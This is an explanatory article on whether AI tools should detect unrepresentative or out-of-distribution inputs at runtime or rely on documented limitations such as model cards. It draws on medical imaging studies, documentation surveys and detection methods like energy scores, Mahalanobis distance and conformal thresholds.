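# Should AI tools check for unrepresentative input data or rely on documented limitations?

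## What is the choice between checking inputs and documenting limits?

An AI tool works best on data that resemble the data its developers used to build and test it. When it is given other data, it usually returns an answer anyway, unless someone has planned for this. Developers have two main ways to handle the problem. They can publish a documented limitation, which states where the tool is untested or known to fail, in a manual, a label or a model card (a structured document on a model's intended use, data, performance and limits). Users then have to judge whether the limitation applies to their own data. Or developers can build in a runtime check, code that examines the data during use and triggers a response when the data look unsuitable. The choice arises for all kinds of AI tools, though much of the evidence comes from medicine.

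A developer trains a hypothetical chest X-ray classifier on scans of adults at three hospitals. For each new scan, the classifier gives a probability of pneumonia. The developer states in the manual that nobody has tested the tool on children or on images from portable scanners. A doctor in an emergency department then runs it on a two-year-old's scan.

If the developer has relied on documentation, the software displays "pneumonia, 91%", just as it would for an adult. The doctor will discount that number only if they have read the manual, remember the sentence about children and connect it with this patient. If the number is wrong, this is a silent failure, meaning that nothing in the output signals the error. If the developer has built a runtime check, the software first reads the patient's age from the image file, or compares the image with the training images, and detects a mismatch. It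 can then show a warning beside the 91%, or withhold the number and send the scan to a radiologist.

In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) ran commercial chest X-ray software on 2,273 scans of patients aged 18 or under. The vendor intended the software for people aged 19 or older, but it still scored the children's scans. On a four-month-old girl's normal scan, it marked the thymus, a gland that is large in infants, as a lesion with an abnormality score of 88%. The threshold for displaying a finding was 15%.

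Leaving aside enlarged hearts, which doctors judge by different criteria in young children, patients aged two or under accounted for 81.5% of the software's mistakes. The team's counts imply a mistake on roughly one scan in four in that age group, against about 3% in older children, which is close to the vendor's figures for adults. (The radiologist who set the standard could see the software's output, which may have made the software look more accurate than it was.) *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, a test of the same product on other children, reports good performance overall, with better results at ages 7 to 14 than at 2 to 6. The documented limit of 19 years was therefore far above the age at which the software's mistakes became common. A doctor who followed that limit, or a check that strictly enforced it, would have discarded many good answers on ten-year-olds.

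That product did fairly well by the standards of its field. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of imaging tools designed for adults, and 18 reported worse performance on children. Tools for detecting lung nodules found 68–100% of them in adults and 26–68% in children.

### Why the software still gives a confident answer

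A standard classifier cannot return "none of the above". The network computes a raw score for each label, and a final step, commonly a function called softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the labels are "pneumonia" and "normal" and the child's scan produces scores of 4 and 1, the probability of pneumonia is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or about 95%. Because of the division, the two probabilities add up to 100% for any image, including a photograph of a cat. The formula only compares the labels' scores with one another and does not measure how closely the image resembles the training data.

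The raw scores are no better a guide, since they depend on the features that helped separate the labels during training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs. It may confidently label an airplane as one of the two animals if the picture contains features that tell cats from dogs. Training didn't require the network to learn the features that distinguish airplanes from both.

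The same mechanism produces errors when classifiers read children's chest X-rays. An infant's heart fills more of the chest than an adult's. Shin and colleagues put the normal ratio of heart width to chest width at below 60% in newborns and below 50% in adults. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained classifiers on four sets of adult X-rays to recognise enlarged hearts, then ran them on healthy children under 11. The younger the children, the more often the classifiers reported an enlarged heart (a correlation of −0.93 between age and the rate of false positives), whichever adult dataset they were trained on. The classifiers had learned a pattern that holds for adults but not for infants, and they applied it to infants in the same way.

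*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) explains why a classifier's confidence often does not drop on strange inputs. Classifiers are least confident near the decision boundary, where the preferred label switches. Low confidence is informative in regions with plenty of training data, because the boundary there runs through cases that really are hard to tell apart. But where training examples are scarce, distance from the boundary means very little, and an unfamiliar input can land far from it and be classified with high confidence.

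*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that, for a common type of neural network, moving far enough from the training data in almost any direction leads to inputs that the network classifies with confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover X-rays, whose pixel values are bounded, but experiments on images suggest a similar problem. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell melanoma from ordinary moles, then tested them on two skin conditions that were absent from the training data. The main network was about as confident in calling these conditions melanoma as it was on true melanomas. It also classified only 77.2% of uncurated photographs from a veterans' medical centre correctly,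 when the researchers' calibration had led them to expect 90.7%.

### One strange scan, or a changed population

The child's scan is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a single input that differs in kind from the data the developer used to train and test the model. Other mismatches involve many inputs at once.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. Formally, P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs X and correct labels Y, differs between training and use. If the hospital with the X-ray classifier opened a children's ward, and a third of its scans then came from children, its data would have shifted. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) measured the effect of such a shift on eight models that they had adapted using only adult X-rays. Six were foundation models, large models that developers pretrain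 on broad data and then adapt. The study reported AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random scan with a given finding above a random scan without it, so guessing scores 50%. The best models scored about 92% on adults and between 77% and 80% on children. One model fell from 81% to 39%, although models with lower scores on adults fell less. The adult and child scans came from different datasets, so age may not explain the whole drop.

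Prevalence shift is a change in how common each outcome is, while the individual cases look the same as before. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists the season and biased selection of samples among its usual causes. Suppose the X-ray classifier catches 90% of pneumonias and correctly clears 90% of healthy chests. In a winter when 20% of scanned adults have pneumonia, 1,000 scans yield 180 correct alarms and 80 wrong ones, so a positive result is right 69% of the time. In a summer when 2% have it, 1,000 scans yield 18 correct alarms and 98 wrong ones, so a positive result is right 16% of the time, even though neither the model nor the look of pneumonia has changed. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) demonstrates that the model's stated probabilities become miscalibrated and that the threshold for raising an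 alarm is no longer the best one.

In an unbalanced dataset, some groups, classes or sources are far rarer than others, or than in the population of interest. For example, children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in seven American health systems, but Erdman and colleagues counted 4,558 children among 489,743 patients, under 1%, across 117 public medical imaging datasets with enough information on age. Imbalance can be in the developer's training data, as in this example, or in data that a user supplies, such as a survey of 950 men and 50 women that a researcher gives to an analysis tool.

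A check therefore has to examine the right unit, whether a single scan or a set of scans. Comparing each scan with the training data would pass all the summer scans, since each shows an ordinary adult chest and only the mix has changed. To catch that change, the software must compare a set of scans with a reference set. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) did this for chest X-rays in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, statistically testing batches of 100 to 1,000 images against 2,000 reference images. But a batch result arrives too late for the first patients in the batch, and a single two-year-old among 500 adults would hardly change the statistics.

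### From a line in the manual to a safe fallback

Once a check finds a mismatch, the developer still has to decide what the software does next, and documentation alone is the weakest option.

| Response | What happens with the child's scan | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | The score appears as it would for an adult | The doctor, from memory of the manual |
| Logged flag | The score appears, and the software records the mismatch in a log | Whoever reviews the log, probably days later |
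| Visible warning | The score appears beside a message that the tool is untested on children | The doctor, who may overlook the message |
| Acknowledged warning | The score appears once the doctor confirms having seen the message | The doctor, who cannot go on without a click |
| Withheld answer | No score appears | The doctor, who reads the scan unaided |
| Safe fallback | No score appears, and the scan goes to the front of a radiologist's queue | The radiologist |

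Withholding an answer is a big step beyond a warning that the doctor must acknowledge, because the developer then decides in advance, for every doctor and every child, whether to trust the number. With the milder options, the doctor sees the number and makes that decision. Withholding an answer is called abstention or selective prediction, or deferral when a person then decides instead. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* recommends abstaining whenever a case has a rare combination of features and sending it to a human examiner. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly recommends that a system identify cases it was not designed for and give no judgment where one may be inappropriate. For example, a bird-species classifier that receives a picture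 of an apple could reply that it found no bird.

Engineers call a design fail-safe if a detected problem leads to a state that does little harm. Classic examples are electrical fuses and the dead man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go. In both cases, the machine can stay in the harmless state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) finds that, in most definitions of the term, the system moves after a failure into a defined state, usually called the safe state. Some situations offer no such state. A self-driving car with a fault can make an emergency manoeuvre and stop, but *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes the resulting "minimal risk condition" from a safe state, because the remaining risk may still be unacceptably high.

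The same doubt applies to the X-ray classifier. Withholding the score is fail-safe when a radiologist is on call, but it may not be at three in the morning in a small hospital. Shin and colleagues point out that clinicians under time pressure often cannot get a radiologist's report and have to rely on their own reading. If the hospital also uses the scores to sort scans by urgency, a scan without a score could fall to the bottom of the list, and the child would wait longer. In *Generalization*, Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) regard deferral as a reasonable interim solution for patients on whom a model is unreliable, provided that an expert clinician takes over and the standard of care stays equivalent. If a developer cannot count on these conditions, abstention is not fail-safe.

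### What speaks for each approach

Documentation costs little and adds no code that can break. It can cover every known limit, including those a check would miss because they don't show up in the data, such as a lack of testing in rural clinics. A hospital can also read it before buying the product, while it can still choose another.

A check runs each time the tool is used, so it works equally well whether or not the doctor has read the manual or remembers it. However, it protects only against the problems it can detect. Reading an age field in the image file is simple, but methods that judge the image itself are much less certain. Goetz and colleagues warn that such methods can share the weakness of the model they guard and fail on exactly the cases where users most need them.

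Developers can do both, and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary AI risk framework that the agency is now revising, calls for both. Under the framework, organisations are to document a system's knowledge limits and how far its performance carries over to new conditions, and to demonstrate that it can fail safely, particularly beyond those limits. Regulators may narrow the choice further, since under safety rules, developers are often expected to design out a hazard before relying on a warning. For the X-ray classifier, the manual might list both gaps in testing, while the software withholds a score for infants and displays a warning for older children. The manual would also have to describe the check, including the cases it misses, because a doctor who believes that the software screens out infants may stop looking at the date of birth.

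## What does published documentation achieve, and where does it fall short?

Developers who document their tools mostly follow a few templates. The best known is the model card, from Mitchell, Wu and colleagues' *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). It runs one or two pages and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under intended use, the developer also lists out-of-scope uses. Under factors, the developer lists whatever could change the model's performance, such as a person's age, the camera or the lighting, and then lists those that have been tested. Any factor that appears only on the first list is a documented limitation. In a sample card for a model that detects smiles, the first list includes skin type, camera and lighting, while the second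 contains only gender and age. The card's test results also show that the model often labels older men as smiling when they are not.

A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics. Its questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The dataset's creators state whether the data are a sample of something larger, whether the sample is representative and how they checked, how large each subgroup is, and any known errors. A researcher who inherited a survey of 950 men and 50 women could learn of the imbalance from its datasheet before running any analysis.

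Clinicians need shorter documentation, and *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) offers a one-page "Model Facts" label with directions and warnings, similar to a drug label. The *Applied Model Card Template* (2024), a draft from the American Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), has fields for the targeted patients, settings that call for caution and known biases. It also pairs each test result with an interpretation and a description of the test data.

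### What a usable limit looks like

Readers can use a stated limit only if they can tell whether it applies to their case. Mitchell and colleagues give the example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), which anyone can check by counting. The sample label from Sendak and colleagues is for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It warns against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in an intensive care unit without further evaluation. A nurse will know whether a patient has already had an episode of sepsis and whether they are in intensive care.

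Many real statements fail this test. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) quote a published card warning that a model "may not generalize well for all use cases". This is true of practically every model, so nobody can act on it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly object to "may generate harmful content" because developers often write it without naming the tests they ran or the failures they saw. A more useful line in Liang and colleagues' sample warns that a model's training data came mainly from biomedicine and that its performance may be poorer in other domains, though it doesn't specify how much poorer.

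The chest X-ray software that Shin and colleagues tested on children shows how much the wording matters. Its manual could describe the same weakness in at least three ways:

| Statement in the manual | Can the doctor tell whether it applies? | Does the doctor learn how large the problem is? |
|---|---|---|
| "Performance may vary between patient populations" | No | No |
| "For patients aged 19 or older" | Yes | No |
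| "Misreads about one scan in four at age two or under, and about 3% in older children. A radiologist should read infants' scans." | Yes | Yes |

The vendor's actual limit resembles the second statement. The figures in the third come from the team's counts, which leave out enlarged hearts. With the third statement, a doctor could keep using the software for a ten-year-old, and a developer could turn the statement into code.

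### How good the documents are

Liang and colleagues studied Hugging Face, a leading public platform for sharing AI models. In October 2022 it held 74,970 models. The 32,111 that had a model card accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards described the model's training, but only 15.4% had an evaluation section and 17.4% a limitations section. Counting models without a card, roughly 7% of all models had a limitations section. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had one. The team's software identified sections by keywords, so it may have missed limitations listed under unusual headings. Even so, developers found it easier to describe how they had built a model than where it fails, and the share of cards with a limitations section was falling.

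The platform has since grown far larger. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counts about 1.25 million cards, covering 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual review of the cards of 500 models, about 80% of which gave no specifics of the training process. It also reports only a weak link between a card's completeness and the model's performance, so a buyer can't treat a thorough card as a sign of a good product.

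A 2026 study by Chae and colleagues is more encouraging about whether model cards exist than about what they contain. It examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. All but two had a card, and about 75% had safety-specific content. But only 183 had a keyword on harmful bias or homogenisation, the reported category closest to unrepresentative data. Keyword counts also don't show whether a card describes a usable limit or gives a vague disclaimer.

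Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on the same platform. The most downloaded tenth had cards with a median of 451 words, against 234 words for the bottom 80%. Longer cards are not necessarily franker, and the team's automated measures couldn't tell the difference. When the researchers looked at 18 popular cards more closely, they found material on intended use, limitations or risks in 12. (Chae and colleagues found no relation between downloads and safety keywords, but they looked only within the top 500. There, the developer's identity mattered more, with Meta and Google using more such keywords than the makers of the Qwen models.)

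Commercial medical tools had similar gaps. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) describes a review of twelve clinical models from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The models' documentation met barely 40% of the 220 recommendations the reviewers took from 15 sets of expert guidelines. It did well on basics such as a model's purpose and training data, but poorly on evidence that the models were fair, reliable and useful. Only a third of the models had been tested outside the setting that supplied their training data. The review is five years old and covers a single company. A US rule later required AI model cards for some health software, but regulators then dropped the requirement.

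Documentation falls short partly because the people who write it rarely benefit from it. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed frameworks and 22 empirical studies. They found that developers often see documentation as less relevant to their promotion than work on the product. Under time pressure, some developers leave questions blank or copy text from another system's documentation.

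Documentation takes little time to write. Liang and colleagues needed an average of 40 minutes to produce a detailed model card. Testing takes more work, because a developer can report performance on children only after collecting children's scans, having experts label them and running the model on them.

### Whether anyone reads and applies them

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none. They uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group. To remove the effect of anything that influenced all models equally, they subtracted the change in the controls' downloads from the change for the models with new cards.

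In the second batch, downloads rose 29% (95% CI 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the control models did not change significantly. In the first batch, downloads rose 2.2%, against 2.4% for the controls. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and the control models' download counts covered it too. With so few models, chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

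More importantly, downloads are a poor measure of whether documentation prevents misuse. A clearly stated limitation should deter people whose data are unsuitable, so an effective card could well reduce downloads. At most, the experiment suggests that fuller cards attract users.

In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed designs to 10 experts, then tested a working interactive card with 20 analysts who had no formal training in machine learning. The card let readers try their own sentences, upload their own data and view the model's performance on chosen subgroups, and it alerted them when a subgroup was small. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand than an ordinary card. All 10 experts doubted that a non-expert would understand an ordinary card or know how to act on it. One expert wondered how many people would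 read everything in advance "when they're actually on the job". The study couldn't show this because the researchers had asked each analyst to explore the cards.

Winecoff and Bogen's review suggests that many people would not read far into the documentation. AI practitioners often skim it and then ask the developers for clarification. This can work inside a company, but a hospital that uses another organisation's model may have nobody to ask. In one study they cite, practitioners with access to data documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher prompted them, and both groups struggled to turn their concerns into concrete plans.

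*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026) identifies lack of time, training and manufacturer information as obstacles to clinicians checking AI tools themselves. More information may not help much on its own. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 420 American physicians to read either five or ten sentences about an AI tool in a fictional case. The longer version added the tool's AUROC and where and on what data the developers had trained it. The added information had no significant effect on the physicians' confidence, their view of the tool's effectiveness or their treatment decisions. But it was background and did not warn that the tool was unsuited to the patient, so the result casts more doubt on the value of general transparency than on the value of stating specific limits.

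Patients seem to find AI labels readable. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which 87% of participants agreed that an AI label was easy to read. These ratings were self-reported, and participants did not have to apply the label to a case.

In the most relevant test, researchers would give users a tool with a documented limit, include some cases beyond that limit, and count how often users set the tool's answer aside. None of these studies did this, so there is very little direct evidence on whether documentation prevents silent failures. Trials of this general kind are feasible. Sendak and colleagues point out that researchers have evaluated "Drug Facts" boxes, short summaries of a medicine's benefits and harms, in several randomised trials. They acknowledge that their own label still needs rigorous testing.

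### What a document can do that a check cannot

Buyers can read documentation before they choose a model. A hospital choosing between two sepsis models can compare which patients the developers tested each one on, and reject a model without results from hospitals like its own. It may also find that it doesn't need AI for the task. Sendak and colleagues recommend a new label whenever a hospital adopts a model, with performance figures for the local population.

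Documentation can also record that a model learned the wrong thing. Sendak and colleagues describe a model that was meant to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They did die less often in the data, because hospitals had sent them to intensive care, where they received more treatment. A hospital that relied on the model to send such patients home would have withdrawn the care that had protected them. Comparing a new patient with the training data would not reveal the problem, since that data included pneumonia patients with asthma. The flaw was that the model had learned to predict death under existing care, and someone who knows how the data came about has to document that.

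The same applies when users give a model suitable data but ask the wrong question. Sendak and colleagues describe a model that predicts death in hospital, built to prompt early conversations about palliative care. During planning, someone asked whether it could also decide who should go to intensive care. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) describes an actual misuse, in which researchers took a tool for estimating the risk of a cancer returning or spreading and applied it to decisions about primary therapy. In either case, a check could find nothing unusual in a patient's record. Labels can cause a similar problem. The sample card for the smile detector warns against using it to judge emotions, because the annotators had labelled only how faces looked.

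Finally, documentation makes outside audits possible. Winecoff and Bogen note that auditors cannot deduce some facts about a system's development, such as which legal or ethical reviews took place, by examining the finished system. Auditors can also test written claims. If a card reports equal accuracy for men and women, they can try to reproduce the result. They have good reason to try, because developers write their own cards. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of a dataset's composition, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity.

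### Group results and single patients

A doctor could reasonably object that a card describes groups, while the decision concerns one patient. Suppose a classifier correctly classified 90% of 1,000 test patients. Its true accuracy for the population they came from is probably between 88% and 92%. But this is an average, and the patient may belong to a small group for which the classifier is wrong half the time.

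Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaking results down by group and by combinations of groups, which helps up to a point. Splitting the 1,000 patients by sex, two age bands, two types of scanner and two hospitals gives 16 groups of about 62 people. A score of 90% in one of those groups is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83% to 97%. Each further division makes the estimates less certain, and no list of groups will include everything unusual about a patient.

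The objection is much weaker when the documentation states a firm boundary. If the developer has never tested the classifier on anyone under 19 and the patient is two, the documentation shows that no test results support the answer. The answer may still be right, since Shin and colleagues' software read most children's scans correctly. A check that compares each patient with the training data can be more specific, but it too relies on how the tool performed on other people. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on documentation alone, but it gives little reason to assume that a check would decide the individual case.

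### Publishing a weakness

Software companies regularly publish flaws in their own products. In the usual procedure, called coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a security flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to prepare a fix. The company then issues an advisory that identifies the affected versions and the update that repairs them, so the reader only has to install the update.

A documented limitation seldom comes with a fix, and in this respect it resembles a drug's list of contraindications more than a security advisory. To fix the errors on infants, the vendor of the X-ray software would probably have to collect many infants' scans, retrain the model and test it again. Until then, doctors must remember to use the workaround in the notice for every young patient.

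Developers do sometimes reduce a known limitation. Mitchell and colleagues' second sample card covers two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. Some users had noticed that the first performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the developers improved this in a later version. But a fix may not reach everyone. Chae and colleagues point out that the developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor or correct the copies that other people use. Developers also build new models with the help of older ones, often without disclosing it, so users may not realise that a warning about the older model concerns them.

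Disclosing a tool's limitations can also help attackers when the people supplying the data want the tool to fail, as spammers, fraudsters and people who post abuse do. If the developer of a moderation filter announces that it is unreliable below 100 tokens, abusive users learn to keep their comments short. Publishing an X-ray classifier's age limit creates no obvious security risk, because young children have no reason to deceive it.

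Secrecy gives only partial protection, because anyone who can submit comments can discover the same weakness by trial and error. It also leaves honest customers uninformed. A sensible compromise is to publish the conditions under which the tool is unreliable, but share working examples of an attack only with customers and auditors until a remedy exists. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) favours more documentation and proposes adding a few security questions to datasheets. Both sides of this argument rely largely on analogy with ordinary software, and there is little evidence on how often attackers exploit the published limits of AI models. Sometimes a runtime check can fix the weakness. If the moderation filter sends every comment under 100 tokens to a human moderator, its developer can publish the limit without giving abusive users an easy way past it.

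## Can a tool tell that one input is unlike its training data?

Software can catch some unsuitable inputs with a single line of code, such as a check of the patient's age in the image file against the manual's age limit. Similar rules can catch an empty field, a scan of the wrong body part or an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 370 °C. These rules take little work to add, and a doctor can see immediately why one has flagged an input.

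They work only if the file contains the information. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used 3,000 scans from two hospitals in Hanoi, and only 468 of the image files gave the patient's age. An age rule would have had nothing to work with on the other 84%. (The hospitals' own files may be more complete than the published dataset.)

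Rules that check one value at a time also miss unusual combinations. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, give the example of a model whose training patients were 25 to 60 years old, while the Hispanic patients among them were all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient would pass separate checks on age and ethnicity, even though the training data included no Hispanic patients over 40. Developers can write rules for combinations too, but even ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations.

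For images, developers can add a quality gate, which measures properties such as blur and brightness and prompts the user to retake the picture if they are poor. This is useful because the user can often fix the problem on the spot. But pictures of acceptable quality can still give unstable results. Young and colleagues tested their melanoma classifier on several photographs of each of 79 skin lesions, taken in the same setting, and the classification differed between photographs for 24 lesions. Rotating or flipping a picture, or changing its brightness or contrast, changed the classification of 16 of 101 lesions. Developers can use this instability as a warning sign by running the model on several altered copies of each image and checking whether the results agree.

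### Scores computed from the model

Rules and quality gates will pass a sharp, correctly labelled picture of a disease that was absent from the model's training data. Researchers mostly try to catch such inputs by computing a score from the classifier. Developers still use the best-known scores, which date from 2016 to 2022.

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. It is the highest probability the classifier gives to any label, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The child's scan scored 95%, so it would pass a check that requires 90%.

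The energy score, from 2020, tries to recover information that softmax discards. If the raw scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the energy is

E = −log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …).

Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, while energy also depends on their size. The child's raw scores of 4 and 1 give an energy of about −4.05. Raw scores of 10 and 7 give the same 95% probability but an energy of about −10.05. If adult scans usually produce energies near −10, the child's scan stands out. This works only if unfamiliar scans produce smaller raw scores, which training doesn't guarantee.

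Other methods look one step further back. Before a network computes its raw scores, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them. Images that the network treats alike have similar features, so a check can measure how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance, which researchers adopted for this purpose in 2018, does so relative to the normal spread of the data:

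d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

Here f is the new image's features, μ is the average for a class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The check computes d² for every class and keeps the smallest value. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5. An image that is 5 units from the average on the second feature alone is one standard deviation away, so d² is 1. An image that is 5 units away on the first feature alone is five standard deviations away, so d² is 25.

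This formula assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud. Nearest-neighbour methods, which became popular for this task in 2022, don't make that assumption. They measure the distance from the new input to, say, the tenth-closest training image, so the software has to store the training features and search them for every new input.

A check can also compare several models trained on the same task. If they agree on familiar inputs but diverge on a new one, the training data probably did not settle the answer. Li and colleagues give the usual way to separate this disagreement from ordinary doubt:

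uncertainty of the average prediction = average uncertainty of the models + disagreement between them.

Researchers measure uncertainty here as entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction between two labels and 0 bits for a prediction made with complete certainty. If two models both give pneumonia a probability of 50%, their average prediction has 1 bit of uncertainty. Each model's own prediction also has 1 bit, so none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. If one model is certain of pneumonia and the other is certain of a normal chest, the average is still 50%, but the full 1 bit comes from disagreement because each model's own uncertainty is 0.

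*Toward Clinically Useful AI* describes a test of this idea on GRACE, a score that estimates a patient's risk after a heart attack. Researchers built a second risk model from the same data and ranked patients by how much the two models' estimates differed. This method needs only summary statistics of the training data, so it is easier to use when the records are private. Among the 1% of patients with the largest differences, GRACE did little better than guessing. For the other patients, it performed as well as in earlier studies. The researchers concluded that the 1% were poorly represented in the data. That is plausible, but the estimates can also differ because a patient's risk is hard to assess.

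### Setting a threshold on known-good data

Whichever score a developer chooses, the software needs a threshold at which to act. Developers rarely have a good sample of the unusual inputs the tool will receive, so they usually set the threshold using known-good data, meaning suitable inputs that they didn't use in training.

For the X-ray classifier, a developer could collect 1,000 new adult scans, compute the Mahalanobis distance of each and sort the results. If 950 scans have a distance below 12, a threshold of 12 passes those 950 and flags the other 50, a false alarm rate of 5%. A threshold that passed 99% would produce a fifth as many false alarms but would also let more unsuitable scans through. The developer can't estimate how many from the adult scans, and so has to test the check separately on children's scans or other unsuitable inputs.

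Conformal p-values turn the same procedure into a formal guarantee. The p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of known-good inputs that are at least as strange) / (1 + number of known-good inputs).

If 19 of 999 known-good scans are at least as far from the training data as the new scan, the new scan's p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. If the software flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it will wrongly flag at most 5% of suitable inputs on average, however crude the score is. This guarantee requires that the known-good scans and future suitable scans come from the same source. It covers only false alarms, so a check that assigned scores at random would also meet it but would miss 95% of unsuitable inputs.

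Scans from a new hospital don't meet the requirement of a common source. Chapagai and colleagues applied an X-ray classifier tuned on scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to scans from Stanford. The share of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) that it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. It still ranked scans with edema above scans without it most of the time (AUROC above 0.82), so the threshold was the main problem. That threshold was for reporting a disease, but one for flagging unusual inputs can fail in the same way. A careful developer would therefore reset the flagging threshold at each site, using local scans that someone has confirmed to be suitable.

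Even with a threshold, these scores can miss a large share of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, setting each threshold to pass 95% of known images. They then supplied images from outside those categories. The maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of them on average, and energy and two related scores missed over 60%. The largest model, trained on internet-scale data, still missed between 45% and 56% of the hardest set, depending on the score.

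The scores did even worse on text. The same team took a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and gave it sentence pairs based on image captions, a kind it had not been trained on. The scores missed 95–96% of these pairs, about as many as flagging 5% at random would miss. However, the pairs posed the same task with the same possible answers, so the model may have judged many of them correctly.

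### Why the scores miss so much

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not solve this, because the scores measure something other than unfamiliarity.

Confidence scores measure doubt about which known label fits. A familiar input can get a low score when more than one label fits, as with a photograph of a computer on a desk that might deserve either of two ImageNet labels. When the researchers compared images that fit several labels with images from outside the known categories, confidence scores separated the two groups poorly (AUROC about 0.6). An unfamiliar input can also get a high score. A network that the researchers trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it had for real trucks.

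Distance scores can use only the features the classifier learned. The team trained another network to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from known images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Given a random dog image and a random known image, the distance would be larger for the dog about 54 times in 100, barely better than guessing.

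A model trained on more than three categories learns richer features. To test how much that helps, the researchers ran an oracle experiment, which gives a detector information that no real one would have. They trained a simple linear classifier on features from four ImageNet networks, using labelled examples of both known and foreign images. Even this oracle could not fully separate new examples on the harder test sets. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better. Still, the result suggests that the features lack much of the information needed to separate the remaining images.

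A second oracle showed that real detectors also fail to use some of the available information. When the researchers restricted the Mahalanobis method to the most informative directions among the features, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. They could identify those directions only because they had the foreign images. Directions that helped with one kind of foreign image made the method worse at detecting others, so a developer who doesn't know which kind will appear can't choose them in advance.

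The obvious remedies have drawbacks of their own:

- **Adding an "other" category.** The team trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.
- **Training the model to be unsure about strange images.** This improved detection on most test sets, but it cut accuracy by over 10 percentage points on altered versions of familiar objects, which the model should have been able to handle.
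- **Using several models.** As the training data grow, the models come to agree with one another, including on inputs unlike anything in the data.
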